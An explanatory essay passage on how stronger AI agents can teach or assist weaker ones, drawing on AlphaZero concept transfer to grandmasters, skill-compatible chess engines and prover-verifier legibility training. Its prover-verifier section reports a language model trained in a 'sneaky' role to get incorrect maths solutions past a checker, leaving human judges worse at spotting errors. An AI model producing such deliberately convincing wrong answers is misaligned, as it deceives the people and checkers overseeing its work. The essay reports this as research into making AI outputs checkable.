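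AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is a puzzle for the older theories. It learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without seeing a human game. The rules and the training method are short, so by the usual measures it learned almost nothing, yet its network is large and it plays better than any person. A grandmaster knows the same rules, so anything AlphaZero could teach a grandmaster about chess is something it computed from those rules.

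### How much a person can take in

Two computers can share everything AlphaZero has learned by copying the numbers in its network, but a person can't receive knowledge that way. In *Living Together* (2017), the computer scientist Neil Lawrence describes this difference with an "embodiment factor", an agent's computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate.

| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
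| Computing power (operations a second) | about $10^{10}$ | about $10^{18}$ |
| Communication (bits a second) | about $10^{9}$ | about 100 |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about $10^{16}$ |

The machine is a desktop computer of the time. The number for a person's computing power is an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the useful computing a brain does. Lawrence puts a question mark beside it. The communication rate is more certain, and he rounds it up from an estimated maximum of 60 bits a second for talking or reading.

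At that rate, someone who read for eight hours every day would take in about 79 megabytes in a year. The desktop computer could send that much in less than a second. When a machine teaches a person, the person's reading speed limits how much the machine can convey, so the machine's choice of what to send matters most.

Lawrence argues that people compensate for their limited communication bandwidth by modelling one another. In his example, a man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa, guesses that her sick mother has died, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she understands that he knows. The sound conveys very few bits, but it is enough because of the context the two already share.

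*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's internal numbers, so a grandmaster and AlphaZero have some concepts in common. Juba and Sudan's users and servers had no such shared concepts.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero worked out

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

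AlphaZero turns a position into a long list of internal numbers, which it uses to judge the position and suggest moves. A search then tries out continuations. Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions favoured ideas the program had learned late in training. They then looked for a small set of weights that made the weighted sum of the internal numbers higher at every step of the continuation the search preferred than in the continuations it rejected. For ideas about what to avoid, the sum had to be lower. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, and other positions that fitted the same weights served as examples of it.

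They tested each candidate on a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the examples. The student trained on some of the examples and then tried others it hadn't seen. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

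This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the rule that the student must start below 20 per cent agreement. Weaker versions may already have known many of the discarded concepts, so the percentage does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

A second filter kept only concepts that could be represented better with the internal numbers from AlphaZero's games than with those from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would have passed both filters.

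The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each was tested on three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

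| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance slightly exposed Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. One grandmaster called an idea in the puzzles useful but "not natural".

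Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these counts and that average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven, which still suggests learning, but much less strongly.

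The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero games for the same length of time, although Schut and colleagues did compare the student network with one trained on random positions. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for hidden ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept, which is about right. The results make it plausible that an expert can learn something a stronger agent worked out, from examples alone, and then use it in new positions.

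### Partners that allow for a weaker player

A stronger agent can also help by leaving the weaker one in a situation it can handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this in a form of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). Each side had a strong engine and a weak one that couldn't consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decided which one played it. The weak engine was Maia, which imitates human players. This version played like someone in about the bottom fifth of players on an online chess site. The usual strong engine was Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

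Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. Expector considers who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the best average prospects. Attuned is a copy of Leela with extra training on 10,000 team games. The table gives each engine's score against Leela, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Strong partner | Team chess against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
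|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three engines were far weaker than Leela on their own, but they beat it when both had a weak partner. The last row rules out the explanation that a weak player simply needs a partner like itself. Expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, giving up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But Expector's weak partner, Maia, gave up 3.37 points a move, while Leela's Maia gave up 4.21.

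Much of Expector's advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version designed only to set traps scored 62.5 per cent, and one designed only to help its partner scored 57 per cent. An engine that can predict a weaker player's mistakes can use those predictions to cause mistakes as well as prevent them.

In another variant, called "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses the move. There are six types, so the message carries at most 2.6 bits. The new engines again beat Leela, with scores of 55 to 60 per cent. Tree did best, although its instructions made its partner's moves slightly worse on average. It gained by making the opponents' next moves even worse.

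The engines depended on a good model of their partner. Expector's score fell to 44 per cent when the weak player was a cut-down version of the engine Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but played in a different style. With engines that imitated 23 particular people, its median score was 53.3 per cent. All the partners were programs, so how well the method would work with real players is still unknown.

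### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

The weaker agent may only have to judge whether an answer is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI to solve primary-school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. They call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, however the writer arrived at it.

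In each training round, the smaller model first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the larger model then wrote new solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward for convincing the smaller model with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. The smaller model trained on a mixture of both in the next round. This resembles an interactive proof, except that the smaller model only had to withstand dishonest writers of the same type as the honest one, and it could still make some mistakes.

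When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the larger model only for correct answers, it solved the most problems, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. Training for legibility kept the solutions readable but made them somewhat less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". As this training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, though only the smaller model had served as a checker during training. People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions.

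The second result matters as much as the first because it means the training also produced a more effective deceiver. The method relied on problems with known answers, so it doesn't yet apply to questions that only the stronger model can solve. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

### Whether some reasoning stays out of reach

Chess may be an unusually easy subject for a strong agent to teach. The board and the rules are fixed, so a person can play through even the best program's games and often see the point of a move afterwards. In medicine, engineering and politics, a stronger agent's options are not limited in this way, and its best solutions might make no sense to people however long it explained them.

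A Roman engineer would learn little from a day in a microchip factory, but with years of lessons in mathematics and physics he might learn how a chip works. He has the same kind of brain as his teachers, so he could compute as much as they can once he had the facts and methods he lacks. His case therefore gives weaker support than it seems to the opposing view, that a weaker agent would only need more time to understand a stronger one's messages.

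Even in a bounded domain such as chess, perfect play can include moves that nobody can explain. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with very few pieces by checking all the possibilities. Some of the wins take hundreds of moves, and grandmasters can't say what many of the moves are for. Hamade and colleagues remark that some chess moves may have no short explanation, since evaluating game trees in general seems to be harder than the problems in NP.

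One can reply that exhaustive search isn't deeper understanding, and that the stronger agent has no more insight into these moves than we do. In a domain much larger than a chess endgame, no agent can check everything, so a successful one must rely on patterns, which it can teach. This is a good answer to the endgame example, but a pattern that is short for a machine may be too long for a person. A one-gigabyte program could summarise a vast amount of data, yet someone reading 60 bits a second for eight hours a day would need more than 12 years to read it.

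With unlimited time and paper, a person could follow anything a computer does, because each step is simple. But at one step a second, a person would need about 32 billion years to follow one second of work by a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second. The dispute is about whether there is a much shorter route to the same result. For a claim such as which player can win a large game of Hex, an interactive proof can convince a weak verifier that the claim is true without helping it understand why. To act well alone in new cases, the weaker agent needs a method it can run in the time it has, and for some tasks there may be none. The stronger agent can then still provide answers one at a time, but no explanation will enable the weaker agent to find them alone.

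The grandmaster experiment can't show how common such tasks are, because Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that a weaker network had been able to learn. The purpose of a task may also matter. A street plan has to make sense to the people who use the streets, so a planner who wanted to serve them would have a reason to keep it simple. A drug, however, can work on patients who don't know how it works.

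A weaker agent that receives what looks like noise can at least test whether it has structure, by showing the first half of the message to another strong agent and asking it to predict the second half. If the prediction is far more accurate than chance, the message has structure that the weaker agent can't see. An agent that could search all the seeds would be able to predict the second half of the generator's million-bit string, which would look random to everyone else.
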